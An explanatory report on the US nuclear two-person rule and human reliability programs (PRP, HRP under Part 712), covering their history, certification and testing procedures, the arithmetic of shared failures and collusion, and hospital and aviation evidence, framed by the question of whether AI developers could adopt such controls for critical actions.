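# The two-person rule and human reliability programs, and whether AI developers could use them

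## What are the two-person rule and human reliability programs?

The two-person rule requires at least two authorised people to take part in, or consent to, an action that could do great harm, so that nobody can carry it out alone. A human reliability program is a system for deciding who may hold a post in which they could do such harm, and for checking them for as long as they hold it. The US nuclear weapons complex has relied on both for decades. The Department of Defense, whose forces hold the weapons, runs the Personnel Reliability Program (PRP). The Department of Energy, whose laboratories and plants build, maintain and dismantle them, runs the Human Reliability Program (HRP).

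Fences, guards and locks keep strangers away from something dangerous, but they don't stop the people whose jobs require access, a few of whom could cause a disaster in minutes. Security specialists call someone with authorised access who causes harm an insider, whether the harm is done by sabotage, by mistake or under pressure. A critical action is one that a single person could perform and that would cause harm that is very large or hard to undo. For the nuclear complex, *§ 712.3 Definitions* in the Code of Federal Regulations lists the outcomes that count as "unacceptable damage": a nuclear detonation, an explosion or fire in the conventional explosive of a nuclear device, the theft or misuse of bomb material, and an interruption of work on nuclear explosives serious enough to affect national security.

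Sabotage may be a smaller problem than poor performance by unwell or intoxicated personnel. In *Sources of Human Instability in the Handling of Nuclear Weapons*, the Stanford physician Herbert Abrams (1986) put the number of people with access to US nuclear weapons at about 120,000. He worried much less about one serviceman running amok than about declining performance from mental illness, alcohol and drugs. Much of his evidence describes the armed forces as a whole. For instance, in a 1980 Department of Defense survey of more than 15,000 people, 27 percent of respondents had taken drugs in the previous 30 days. Drug use had fallen by the time he wrote, and the rate may well have been lower among nuclear personnel, whom the services screened. But he also considered boredom, isolation and disrupted sleep common causes of poor performance, and these are if anything worse in a missile bunker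 or a submarine than elsewhere in the military.

### Controlling the act and controlling the person

The two-person rule arranges work so that one person's decision is never enough to carry out an action. It doesn't try to change the people involved. The US military calls it the two-person concept, and the Air Force's version requires each person to know the task well enough to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step by the other. The best-known example is the missile crew with its two launch keys. Banks apply the same idea when they split a vault's combination between two employees. Cloud-computing companies now sell software that holds a risky request until a second authorised person approves it, which is called multi-party authorization.

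A human reliability program screens and monitors people who hold dangerous posts. Supervisors, doctors and security officials judge whether someone is fit for the post, and their formal approval is called certification. They then keep checking through reports from colleagues, medical examinations, drug tests and reviews of records, which together are called continuous evaluation. If doubts arise, they take the person off the work temporarily or permanently. The program makes it less likely that a certified technician is someone who would do the wrong thing, but it doesn't physically prevent the technician from doing it.

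Nuclear organisations use the two together because each partly makes up for the other's weaknesses. A second person protects only if that person is sober, alert, competent and willing to object. Abrams recounts a case, described by congressional investigators in 1982, in which a married couple in an army nuclear missile battalion ran a marijuana trade and said that 125 others in the unit were users. Twenty-three of those were in the PRP, and they stayed in it because the army lacked hard evidence against them. If two soldiers from such a unit are paired, the second may be no check on the first. Dumas (2001) makes the general point that nuclear forces require people to act in groups, but that moving responsibility from an individual to a group does not by itself protect against error, illness or malevolence.

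Missile submarines are a clear example of the dependence. One drugged or disturbed sailor could not launch a missile, because the procedure required several crew members to agree. But in 1986, according to Abrams, the navy's submarine missiles lacked the coded locks that kept some other weapons unusable without a release from higher command. A captain and crew who agreed among themselves could have fired without orders, so the country's safety depended on their sanity.

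Initial screening can miss people whose condition changes later. Abrams cites Christy and Rasmussen (1963), who observed that the navy's most dangerous situations had involved men who showed no sign of psychiatric disturbance when they first took up sensitive duties. This is a reason to keep evaluating people after the first examination and to keep the two-person rule, since someone the doctors missed still has to get past a colleague. A later paper, *Human reliability and safety in the handling of nuclear weapons* (Abrams, 1991), treats both the stability of those who handle the weapons and effective safeguards on their use as essential.

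The two controls can also partly substitute for each other. Under the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Personnel Reliability Program* (1993), a person near a weapon did not normally count as having access to it if an escort or guard went along, so a supervised visitor needed no certification. An undated Department of Energy guide for HRP staff applies similar reasoning to posts outside the standard categories. Before nominating such a post for the program, a manager must consider whether tighter physical or administrative controls would make this unnecessary, and must put those controls in place if they are practical.

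### Where the programs came from

Concern about unstable people in military posts goes back at least to the 1950s. In 1957 Kleinmann and Krise, whom Abrams quotes, described the psychotic serviceman as a severe danger to himself, to those around him and to his unit's mission. Governments also worried about who would be able to fire nuclear weapons. In 1963 Canada accepted American nuclear warheads for its Bomarc anti-aircraft missiles under a dual-key arrangement. This was the two-person rule applied to states, since both countries had to consent before anyone could use the warheads.

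The Department of Defense set up the PRP during the Cold War and later extended the approach to people who work with chemical and biological weapons. Its 1993 directive, which replaced a 1985 version, reserved nuclear duties for people who were emotionally stable, physically capable and of proven reliability and competence. The detailed procedures are now in a manual, the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Personnel Reliability Program* (2015), which the department had amended four times by May 2022. Colón-Francia and Fortner (2014) reported for the Air Force in *AF improves its personnel reliability program* that the program's standards apply on and off duty, and that the officials who certify people, normally their commanders, assess them constantly.

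The HRP is newer, but it developed from earlier programs. The first was the Personnel Security Assurance Program, which the Department of Energy put into regulation in 1989. It covered people with access to, or responsibility for, special nuclear material, as well as others who could do unacceptable damage to national security. Special nuclear material is the legal term for plutonium and certain kinds of uranium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. The strictest rules apply to Category I material, which is plutonium or highly enriched uranium in the quantities and forms most useful for making a bomb.

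The other predecessor, the Personnel Assurance Program, was about safety. It covered nuclear explosive duties, which are jobs that give a person custody of or access to a nuclear explosive. A nuclear explosive is the assembly that can produce a nuclear detonation, and it becomes part of a nuclear weapon when joined to a missile or another military delivery system. The program was meant to keep anyone whose mental or physical condition might lead to an accidental or unauthorised detonation out of these jobs. The department wrote the program into regulation only in 1998, but the procedures were already longstanding.

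The two programs had grown alike, and the Department of Energy's *Human Reliability Program* (2002) proposed merging them, arguing that the department could not justify the money and time needed to run both. The department received 212 written comments, heard 41 more at public hearings, and issued the final rule, also titled *Human Reliability Program* (2004), in January 2004. The merger mostly raised requirements to the stricter of the two levels. Everyone in the merged program had to undergo psychological evaluation, previously required only of people who worked on nuclear explosives, and complete a yearly security questionnaire, which only the other program had required. Random alcohol testing for the whole group was new.

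The HRP rule, Part 712 of Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, was still in force in July 2026. That May, the Department of Energy had issued *Zero-Based Regulating* (2026), a rule that would have made Part 712 expire after five years unless the Secretary of Energy extended it. The department wrote the May rule to carry out a presidential order that energy regulations should lapse unless an agency renews them. Most of the regulations it covered would have expired after one year, but Part 712 and some others were given five because they bear on the protection of staff, sites, materials and information. The department withdrew the May rule after critical public comments on July 9, four days before it was due to take effect. An identical proposal was still pending that month, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *DOE Withdraws Direct Final Rule on Zero-Based Regulating* (2026).

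### Why a security clearance is not enough

A reliability program involves more checks than a security clearance. A clearance is a judgement about a person's loyalty and whether they can be trusted with secrets, and it lets them see the classified information their work requires. The Department of Energy's Q clearance allows access up to the level of Top Secret. Everyone in the HRP must have a Q clearance, but the department's guide lists it as only the first of many requirements, which also include medical and psychological assessments, drug and alcohol tests and a supervisor's review.

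The Code of Federal Regulations defines reliability as a person's ability to adhere to security and safety rules, which is different from willingness. A completely loyal engineer who has slept three hours a night since a death in the family, or who has started a medicine that slows her reactions, can keep a secret as well as ever, but she should probably not be handling plutonium this week. A clearance investigation that reviews her past every few years is unlikely to find the problem in time. In its guide, the Department of Energy asks colleagues to report concerns such as unusual stress, uncontrolled anger, repeated absence from work and recurring money trouble, most of which would be considered private in an ordinary office.

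Regulation reflects this difference by distinguishing security concerns from safety concerns. A security concern is information that casts doubt on whether certifying someone is consistent with the national interest. A safety concern is a condition, practice or violation that creates a reasonable probability of injury, property damage or environmental harm. Under the 2004 rule, the clearance authorities handled removals based on a security concern, while a person who lost HRP duties for another reason could contest the decision under the program's own procedure. A failure of reliability therefore need not cast doubt on a person's loyalty. The military takes the same view. Under its 1993 directive, a refusal or loss of certification is not a punishment and does not necessarily count against a person in other work.

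The boundary is less clear in practice. A confirmed positive test for illegal drugs could be treated as a health or judgement problem, but the Department of Energy's guide classes it as a security concern, so the person leaves HRP duties at once and the clearance authorities take up the case. Someone who fails an alcohol test goes home and may not perform those duties for 24 hours. Both people may have been unfit for work, but the one who tested positive for drugs could lose a clearance, presumably because the drug is illegal and alcohol is not.

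### The question for AI developers

Companies that build advanced artificial intelligence also have employees who can do a great deal alone. Much of what is valuable or dangerous at such a company is in the model weights, the numbers learned in training that make up an AI model. A thief can copy the weights without removing the original and then run the model on suitable computers. The company produces the weights in a training run, a long computation on many specialised chips that adjusts them until the model performs well. Deployment means putting the finished model to use, whether the company offers it to customers or uses it internally.

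Somebody at an AI developer has to start and alter training runs, hold the permissions to move the weights, and switch a deployed model's safeguards on or off. Some of these may be critical actions in the sense used in nuclear work, and a company could in principle require two people for them or certify the staff who perform them. The nuclear system, however, covers a few well-defined dangerous objects, has a government behind it, and relies on a workforce that has accepted medical and psychological examination as part of the job. Its designers also did not have to account for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a code editor, a browser or company accounts. Agents do a growing share of the work at AI developers and can hold the same permissions as an employee. Which parts of the nuclear system would still work in such a company, and how much would they burden the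 people who work there?

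## How does the two-person rule work, and when does a second person help?

Putting two people in a room does not by itself satisfy the two-person rule. For the plants that assemble and dismantle American warheads, the current text is the Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive Safety* (2026), an order that the department approved in August 2026 to replace a version from 2020. Each member of a two-person team must:

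- hold certification in the HRP;
- have authorised access to the area where the nuclear explosive is;
- have technical knowledge of the task;
- know the safety and security requirements that apply to it;
- be in a position to detect an incorrect or unauthorised act and take appropriate action.

A trusted colleague who doesn't understand the task fails the third condition, and an expert who is looking the other way fails the fifth.

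The U.S. Air Force's *DAFI91-101* (2020, amended April 2022) sets nearly the same conditions for its own nuclear units, except that it requires certification under the PRP rather than the HRP. A commander authorises each team member, and a supervisor verifies that the person qualifies. Anyone on a team who sees a wrong step must act immediately to prevent or stop it, and report it to a supervisor.

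Most of this takes place in what the Air Force calls a no-lone zone, an area that nobody may occupy alone. Units mark the zone at its internal entrance but may not put up signs outside, presumably because a sign would show an intruder where to go. A violation occurs when a lone person in the zone has had the opportunity to tamper with a weapon or a critical component, even if they touched nothing. A team member may therefore use a lavatory inside the zone, out of sight of the others, if the rest of the team knows where they are and the lavatory gives no access to the weapon. A visitor who doesn't qualify needs a whole team as escort, and the escorts must be able to recognise a wrong act by the visitor.

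The Air Force restricts who can be paired with whom. Two people who hold only interim certification can't form a team, and the guard at the entrance can't count as the partner of somebody inside. A pilot with interim certification also can't fly a single-seat aircraft loaded with nuclear weapons. A fully certified pilot apparently can, and because there is no second person in the cockpit, the Air Force has to rely on the reliability program alone.

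The Department of Energy applies the rule at two levels. Zone coverage requires only the five conditions. Person-to-person coverage is stricter, and workers must use it when a slip or a malicious act would be especially dangerous: when conventional high explosive is exposed, when someone could reach the cables of its detonators, or when the device is connected to certain electrical test equipment. Nobody may then be alone within about six feet of the device. Both team members must watch every operation, and each is responsible for the safety of all the work. One person reads a step of the written procedure aloud, the workers carry it out, and someone records that it is complete. A team member may read the steps only if both members can move away from the explosive during the reading. Otherwise, a third person must read them.

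During assembly, this stricter coverage starts when workers open the container of conventional explosive. It ends once a detonation would require coded signals or the physical conditions that the weapon's designers specified. The rule is therefore strictest while the weapon's own safeguards are incomplete. Physical barriers can also relax the rule. If a cover prevents a lone person from reaching the dangerous part, zone coverage is enough. The department requires no team while the explosive is behind a dual-lock system or another security system that its safety experts have evaluated. The Air Force stores some components in a similar way. Every entrance has two padlocks, no individual can open both, and motion detectors report to a staffed post elsewhere.

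### Launching a missile

The launch procedure for the Minuteman, the United States' land-based intercontinental missile, shows how physical design can enforce the rule. Two officers sit in an underground launch control centre. A launch order contains an authorisation code, and the officers keep the matching code in a sealed envelope inside a safe with two locks. Each officer can open only one lock, so neither can reach the envelope alone. When an order arrives, they open the safe together, compare the codes and must agree that the order is valid.

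Each officer then puts a launch key into a slot on the control panel, and they turn the keys at the same moment. The slots are too far apart for one person to reach both, so even an officer willing to disobey regulations can't turn both keys alone. In the usual public account, a second two-person crew in another launch control centre must also verify the code and turn its own two keys before the missiles launch.

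On a submarine, the commanding officer and the executive officer must agree that a launch order is valid, and the weapons officer must also confirm it. The crew distributes the keys among several people. Some keys are in safes that nobody on board can open until the combination arrives with the launch order. This addresses Abrams's concern about a crew launching without orders.

These steps establish that an order is authentic, but they don't test whether it is wise. In late 1973, when Richard Nixon was president, Major Harold Hering was training at Vandenberg Air Force Base to join a Minuteman crew. Hering, an Air Force officer who had flown rescue helicopters in Vietnam, raised this problem by asking how he could know that an order to launch his missiles "came from a sane president".

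The Air Force took Hering out of training. When he couldn't get a satisfactory answer, he asked for other duties, but the service moved to discharge him for failing to show acceptable qualities of leadership. He appealed. The Air Force told the board of inquiry that an officer who carries out launch orders has no need to know whether an order is lawful. Hering replied that he did have a need to know, because he was a human being. The board ruled against him in 1975. People still disagree about what he had been willing to do. General Russell Dougherty recalled that Hering attached his own conditions to obeying a launch order, while Hering maintained that he had always been committed to following orders and wanted to learn what checks existed higher up.

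The president could then, and still can, order a nuclear launch without anyone else's consent. The two-person rule therefore applies only to carrying out the order, and one person still decides whether to give it. The Air Force's position has some logic, since a crew that judged every order on its merits might refuse a proper one in the few minutes available. But under any version of the rule in which two people check only that a request is genuine, they can catch a forged request and will still carry out a disastrous one if it comes from someone authorized to make it.

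### What a second person adds, in numbers

Simple arithmetic shows why a second person can help so much and how quickly the benefit can shrink. The figures are illustrative and do not come from nuclear work.

Suppose a person has a probability *p* = 0.001 of failing at a critical action, either by doing the wrong thing or by letting someone else do it. If two people fail independently, the probability that both fail is *p*², or one in a million.

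Independence is a strong assumption, however. Two technicians on the same night shift may both be exhausted, and two people who learned a task from the same faulty manual will probably make the same mistake. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats two safeguards that were assumed to be independent. Suppose that a tenth of each person's failures come from causes that affect both people at once. The chance that they fail together is then about

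0.1*p* + (0.9*p*)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081,

or one in ten thousand. That is a hundred times worse than the independent case, though still ten times better than one person alone. Nearly all of it comes from the first term, the shared causes. Adding a third person who is exposed to the same causes would hardly change the result, because it would shrink only the second term, which is already negligible. Reducing the shared part from a tenth of failures to a hundredth would make joint failure about nine times rarer. In this model it is therefore much more useful to make the two people different from each other than to add a third.

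The calculation is different for deliberate wrongdoing, because an insider may be able to choose his partner. Suppose one colleague in a thousand would agree to help him. If a supervisor assigns him a partner at random, the chance that the partner would agree is 0.1 percent. If he can approach 50 colleagues, the chance that at least one would agree is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 5 percent.

Someone looking for an accomplice also risks being reported each time he approaches a colleague. If one in five of those who refuse would report him, and a report ends the plot, his chance of finding an accomplice before being reported falls to about half a percent. Organisations can therefore make collusion harder without finding more honest people, by assigning partners rather than letting people choose their own and by making suspicious approaches easy to report.

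The rule also blocks some proper actions. If each sound person is absent or wrongly refuses 2 percent of the time, and both must agree, about 4 percent of proper actions are blocked (1 − 0.98²). Some organisations reduce this problem by letting any two members of a larger group approve, which approval software commonly allows. The table shows the case of three people.

| Arrangement | Chance that a wrong action gets through | Chance that a proper action is blocked |
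|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 in 1,000 | 2% |
| Two people, independent failures | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 4% |
| Two people, a tenth of failures shared | about 1 in 10,000 | about 4% |
| Any two of three people, independent failures | about 3 in 1,000,000 | about 0.1% |

If any two of three people can approve an action, there are three possible pairs that might fail together. This roughly triples the risk of a wrong action, but that risk was tiny to begin with, and absences now rarely prevent approval. This looks like a good tradeoff for preventing errors, but it is a worse one for stopping an insider, who now has two possible accomplices.

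### Can a second person make things worse?

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged Congress to put more guards at nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could backfire in three ways. The first is common-mode error, also called common-cause failure. Each new guard might be working with the attackers, and a single traitor in the right place could defeat the whole force. The second is social shirking, in which people take less care because they assume someone else is watching. The third is overcompensation, in which an organisation that feels better protected takes greater risks.

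All of these could affect a pair of technicians as well as a guard force. The second technician is another person with access to the weapon, each may rely on the other to notice a mistake, and a manager may drop another safeguard because two people are present.

Matthew Bunn, a Harvard specialist in nuclear security, accepted that the problem was real but thought that the outcome depended on numbers nobody had. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, showed this with Sagan's model of shirking, in which a guard working alone is 75 percent effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. With six guards, effectiveness falls to zero. Bunn changed the model so that each additional guard cut everyone's effectiveness by 15 percent of its current value, and it no longer fell to zero. He considered this version more plausible because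 many facilities employ large guard forces, and their managers evidently believe that more than a handful of guards can work.

The case for going from one person to two is even stronger in the models. A pair's effectiveness here is the chance that at least one member does the job. In Sagan's version, each member of a pair is 60 percent effective, so the pair is 84 percent effective, compared with 75 percent for one guard. Adding a third guard brings no further gain. In Bunn's milder version, the pair is about 87 percent effective. For a pair to be no better than one person, shirking would have to cut each member's effectiveness from 75 percent to 50 percent. That drop is large but possible, and the calculation leaves out betrayal and shared causes of failure.

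Bunn also argued that more staff can make betrayal easier to contain. A larger guard force can keep two people present wherever one insider could cause a catastrophe, while a very small one may not have enough people to do so. Russia's nuclear weapons guards used a three-man rule. But he thought hurried expansion could do harm in ways Sagan had not mentioned, such as longer hours, lower hiring standards and weaker background checks. If a workplace introduces a two-person rule without hiring, people will have to spend more of their time on checks, and tired checkers may all miss the same thing.

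A later simulation partly supported Sagan. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) used Sagan's three hypotheses to build a simple model of a security system, then added guards to it. Common-mode error made the system less secure as it grew, and shirking wasted effort and worsened this loss of security. Overcompensation did not cause a backfire. Because the model assumes Sagan's hypotheses, it shows what would happen if people behaved as he described, but provides little evidence of how often they do.

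The nuclear rules already address some of these problems. The Department of Energy tries to prevent shirking by making both members of a close-coverage team responsible for the whole operation and requiring both to watch each step. The Air Force doesn't let two interim-certified people form a team, to guard against shared weaknesses. It also doesn't let anyone know both combinations of a double-locked door during certain maintenance work, to guard against an insider getting both halves of a secret. In one version of that procedure, a seal with a serial number backs up the locks, and the maintenance team must confirm the number with someone at another site.

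Reading a procedure aloud makes steps harder to skip, but it is a less complete safeguard because both workers hear the same words, so an error in the text could mislead them both. The department tries to catch such errors earlier by having the laboratories that design the weapons review new procedures before anyone uses them. All of these measures depend on people carrying them out, and in 2007 several crews in succession at Minot Air Force Base failed to notice that missiles they were handling carried nuclear warheads.

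Bunn found no public data on how strong Sagan's effects were at real sites, and he proposed measuring them in exercises with mock break-ins, which US nuclear facilities already ran. But guards are least likely to shirk when they know someone is testing them, as they do in these exercises.

### Evidence from hospitals

Hospitals offer better measurements, because nurses give large numbers of medicines and many hospitals require a second nurse to check the riskier ones. The two nurses verify the patient, the drug and the dose before one of them gives it. *Oncology nurses’ beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic comparison that found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medications with double-checking and 2.98 with single-checking. The researchers who made the comparison doubted that such a small difference mattered clinically.

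The difference is also far smaller than it would be if the nurses' errors were unrelated. Two nurses who each independently made 2.98 errors per 1,000 medications would both go wrong on the same medication only about 0.009 times per 1,000. The actual reduction was 29 percent. If nurses prepared medicines equally carefully with and without a second nurse checking, the second nurse missed about seven in ten errors. The illustration above, in which a tenth of failures are shared, may therefore be optimistic for routine work.

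Later research is mixed. Koyama, Maddox and Li (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, found 13 studies of the practice and rated three as high quality. Only one of those three showed that double-checking lowered the error rate. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers*, agreed that good studies were scarce but objected to abandoning the checks for that reason, and recommended using them judiciously. The objection is fair because a lack of good evidence for a practice does not show that it fails.

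There is experimental evidence that a second nurse can help. In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) randomly assigned 43 pairs of emergency and intensive care nurses to single or double checks, using a simulated patient and planted errors. Nurses were more likely to find the errors when they double-checked. As in Bunn's exercises, though, the participants knew they were in a study and probably paid more attention than they would at the end of a long shift.

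Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors*, observed 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses to 1,523 children in hospital. The nurses nearly always did the required double checks, but rarely did them independently. Usually the check was "primed", meaning that the second nurse already knew the first nurse's answer, as when a colleague holds up a syringe and asks her to confirm that it contains five millilitres. Compared with single checks, primed checks did not reduce the number or severity of errors. Double checks took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses.

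Westbrook and colleagues also found that errors were less likely and less serious when nurses did a double check that the rules did not require. One possible explanation is that a nurse who asks for help has a real doubt, so her colleague takes the request seriously. The nurses who ask may also be more careful. Because the researchers observed the nurses rather than assigning them to check or not, their data can't easily separate the two explanations.

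Checks deteriorate for ordinary reasons. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded rooms, the lack of a second nurse and a feeling that the check isn't necessary. The review also warns that a record of a completed check doesn't prove that two people checked independently. A manager who counts signatures may therefore see almost perfect compliance on a ward where the second nurse adds nothing.

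Medication checks are an imperfect guide to nuclear work. A nurse may check many doses in a shift, while a team working on exposed explosive follows a slow procedure, has one task, and knows what a mistake could do. The team probably pays closer attention. But the hospital results are a reason to doubt any calculation that simply multiplies two small probabilities. They also suggest that a check is more effective when the second person works out the answer before seeing the first person's, and when the organisation keeps such checks rare enough for people to take them seriously.

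### The second person in the cockpit

In March 2015 the captain of Germanwings Flight 9525 left the cockpit to use the toilet. The co-pilot locked the door behind him and deliberately flew the aircraft into a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. US rules already required two crew members in the cockpit at all times. Within days, many other aviation authorities and airlines adopted the same requirement, so that a flight attendant would enter the cockpit whenever a pilot left it. Some authorities later made the requirement a recommendation, and by the end of April 2017 Germanwings and other German airlines had dropped it.

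This was a weak form of the two-person rule by nuclear standards. A flight attendant usually lacks the technical knowledge to tell an unusual but proper descent from a deliberate crash, and might recognise the danger too late to overpower a pilot at the controls. But she could open the door, and the captain of Flight 9525 was locked out, so even an untrained second person might have made a difference there. However, each exchange of places means opening the door that protects the cockpit from everyone in the cabin. It also puts one more person within reach of the controls, which is the concern Sagan raised about guards.

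Pilots crash airliners on purpose so rarely that Germany would probably have had no other case in two years even without the procedure. Accident statistics therefore can't show whether the airlines were right to drop it.

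## How does the Department of Energy certify, monitor and remove people?

Every member of a two-person team at a warhead plant must hold HRP certification. The two-person rule therefore depends on how well the Department of Energy certifies people, monitors them and removes them from the work when something goes wrong. Part 712 sets out the procedure, which this section describes in the order a worker goes through it.

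### Which posts need certification

The Department of Energy requires certification for four kinds of post:

- posts with access to Category I special nuclear material, or with responsibility for transporting or protecting it;
- posts with nuclear explosive duties, or with responsibility for working with, protecting or transporting nuclear explosives, nuclear devices or selected components;
- posts with access to information about weaknesses in the systems that protect these things in transit;
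- any other post whose holder could significantly affect national security or cause unacceptable damage, if a senior official approves its inclusion.

Some people in the program may never come near a weapon. For example, an analyst who studies how an attacker might stop a convoy needs certification because of what she knows.

The last category could grow without limit, so the department allows additions only when no practicable control would make certification unnecessary. A second lock might be enough, or a change in duties so that the person no longer works near the material. A senior official, such as the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department responsible for nuclear weapons, must approve the addition, rather than the manager. Posts in the three listed categories need certification regardless of other controls.

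### Getting certified

A candidate needs a Q clearance and must sign releases that let officials collect and share information about them. They must also take drug and alcohol tests, complete initial instruction, and go through four reviews, which the department then repeats every year. Normally, they must finish all of this before starting the work. If the department adds an existing post to the program, the person in it must immediately sign the releases and take the initial instruction, or leave the post. The remaining checks follow as quickly as possible.

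Candidates must not have used any hallucinogen in the previous five years and must be free of flashbacks from earlier use. The department defines a flashback as an involuntary return of a hallucinatory experience long after the person took the drug. The likely reason for both requirements is that a sober technician could have a flashback while holding a component. Part 712 sets no comparable waiting period for other illegal drugs. Someone who completes an approved rehabilitation program for drugs or alcohol can return to the work, but faces unannounced tests and counselling for three years.

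Some posts also require a counterintelligence evaluation, which may include a polygraph (lie-detector) test. Another passage of Part 712 still seems to require this evaluation for every candidate, but the Department of Energy told a contractor who asked that only people in designated posts need it, and that they must repeat it at least every five years.

The department resolves any doubt about a candidate's eligibility against the candidate. A rejected candidate has no right to a hearing under Part 712, because the hearing reviews the loss of a certification, which the candidate never had.

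### The four yearly reviews

Certification lasts for no more than 12 months. To renew it, the worker goes through four reviews, each by a different person.

| Review | Who does it | What they look at | Who receives the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisory review | The worker's supervisor | What the supervisor personally knows of the worker's conduct and performance | The HRP management official |
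| Medical assessment | A designated physician and a designated psychologist | Medical history, a physical examination, laboratory tests, medicines, a psychological interview and the demands of the job | The site's medical director, who makes a recommendation to the HRP management official |
| Management evaluation | The HRP management official, who may work for the department or a contractor | The results of the supervisory and medical reviews and of drug and alcohol tests | The HRP certifying official |
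| Security review | A personnel security specialist | The worker's personnel security file | The HRP certifying official |

The certifying official then makes the decision. This is the senior federal manager at the site, or someone that manager has designated.

The supervisor works from a list of 13 kinds of warning sign, but doesn't have to diagnose anything. Besides the stress, anger, absence and money trouble mentioned earlier, the list includes arrests, deceit, threats to life or property, suicidal tendencies, carelessness at work and marked changes in behaviour. A good supervisor who has worked beside someone for years will probably notice a change before a doctor who sees that person once a year, but may also be a friend and reluctant to report it.

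The medical assessment covers mental health, eyesight, hearing, heart disease and the side effects of medicines. The physician and psychologist can't begin until the employer gives them a job task analysis, a formal description of what the post requires, so they assess each person's fitness for a particular job. For instance, poor colour vision could matter much more for someone who connects coloured cables than for a guard.

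The psychologist interviews every worker each year and can adapt the questions to the answers. A standardised psychological test is required only at entry and every third year, although the site's medical director can order further evaluation at any time. So in most years the psychological check is mainly an interview, and its value depends on the psychologist's skill and the worker's candour.

Several rules limit who can see medical and security information. The psychologist may give the results only to the designated physician or the site's medical director, and keeps the psychological record separate from the rest of the medical file. The HRP management official sees the medical conclusions but ordinarily has no access to the personnel security file. If a security specialist finds signs of a mental health problem in that file, the specialist may pass them to the doctors, who may share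 them only with the certifying official, subject to privacy law.

These limits protect the worker's privacy, but they also divide the evidence among several people. The supervisor may know that a technician has been quarrelling with colleagues, the physician that he has started taking sleeping pills, and the security specialist that he is in debt. None of these facts would be alarming alone. The management official and the certifying official are responsible for noticing the pattern, and they work largely from other people's summaries.

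The department also oversees the psychologists and physicians who evaluate staff. The designated psychologist needs a doctorate and at least three years of clinical experience after earning it. Both the psychologist and the physician must immediately tell the site's medical director about matters such as criminal charges against them, action against their licence, treatment for alcohol or drug problems, and any illness that might affect their work. The medical director evaluates their performance every two years and can suspend either of them.

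### Checks between the reviews

Each certified worker must take at least one random drug test and one random alcohol test every 12 months. Workers must report for a test within two hours of being notified, though a site may set a shorter limit. The department treats arriving late as refusing the test.

The alcohol limit that triggers the 24-hour removal described earlier is 0.02 grams per 210 litres of breath, a quarter of the limit for drivers in most American states. People with nuclear explosive duties may not drink in the eight hours before scheduled work. If a supervisor calls them in unexpectedly, someone must ask whether they have drunk in the past eight hours. A worker who answers no can start, but may still have to take an alcohol test.

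A worker who refuses a random drug test is immediately removed from HRP duties, pending a decision on reliability. But refusing a random alcohol test counts as a result of exactly 0.02, so a heavily drunk worker might do better to refuse the test than to take it. After a serious incident, refusing either test leads to immediate removal.

One test a year is unlikely to catch occasional drug use, but much more likely to catch a habit. If a drug remains detectable for three days, a test on a random day has a 3/365 chance, or less than 1 percent, of detecting a single use that year. For someone who takes the drug every week, the chance is 3/7, or about 43 percent. Testing may deter both kinds of use because workers don't know the date, but a worker who has gone eleven months without a test can work out that one is due soon.

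Supervisors can also order a test when they suspect a worker is under the influence of drugs or alcohol. At least two supervisors or managers must agree, and one must be in the worker's direct chain of supervision or belong to the medical staff. They need specific facts, such as the smell of alcohol, erratic behaviour or a credible, corroborated report. This is a small two-person rule that prevents one hostile manager from ordering the test alone.

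Much of the remaining monitoring depends on what workers disclose. They must immediately tell the medical staff about any physical or mental condition that requires medication or treatment. After five or more consecutive days of sick leave, they must see the medical staff in person, and their supervisor must receive a written recommendation before they return to normal duties. They must also report anything that might affect their own ability to do the job or indicate a reliability problem in a certified colleague. They can report to a supervisor, a doctor, the psychologist or the management official, which helps if the concern is about the supervisor.

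A worker who reports his own depression may lose his duties for a while, which gives the people with the most to disclose a reason to keep quiet. The department tries to encourage disclosure by stating that temporary removal is not a finding of unfitness and is not in itself a reason to cut pay or benefits, though workers may not believe this.

### Removing someone: an invented case

Carl Dietz, a hypothetical technician, handles plutonium at a contractor's plant. Over two months he misses several shifts, shouts at a colleague and skips a step in a safety procedure. His supervisor comes to believe he isn't reliable. The supervisor doesn't need proof, but the belief has to be reasonable and based on at least one of the listed warning signs.

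The supervisor must then immediately take Dietz off his HRP duties and bar him from the areas where the plant keeps Category I material, even with an escort. This is stricter than the Department of Defense's old practice of letting uncertified visitors near a weapon if someone accompanied them. The stricter rule makes sense because Dietz knows the building and its procedures better than an ordinary visitor would. The supervisor has 24 hours to notify the HRP management official, who directs a temporary removal and must tell Dietz in writing within five business days.

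The management official now looks into the problem. If it were a security concern, such as evidence of theft, the management official would have to notify the certifying official and the department's personnel security office, which would examine Dietz's clearance. If it appears to be medical, the management official must get a recommendation from the medical staff. If the management official concludes that Dietz still meets the requirements, Dietz goes back to work and the supervisor receives a written explanation.

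Suppose the official concludes that Dietz no longer qualifies. The official writes a case chronology, which explains the events and actions behind that conclusion, and sends it to the certifying official. The certifying official can reinstate Dietz, perhaps with medical restrictions, extend the removal while he has treatment, or recommend that the site manager revoke his certification. Here the certifying official chooses treatment. Part 712 sets no maximum length for a temporary removal, so this stage can last a long time.

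Dietz completes the treatment, but the medical staff remain unsure whether he can cope with stress. The site manager must either reinstate him or revoke his certification, and revokes it because doubt counts against the worker. The management official writes a report giving the grounds, a government lawyer reviews it, and the manager sends it to Dietz with a letter explaining his options. The manager may withhold parts of the report that privacy or freedom-of-information law exempts from disclosure.

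He has 20 working days to respond before the decision becomes final. He can ask the manager who ruled against him to reconsider, but the manager's answer is then final. Or he can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge from the department's Office of Hearings and Appeals, who works for the department but not for the plant.

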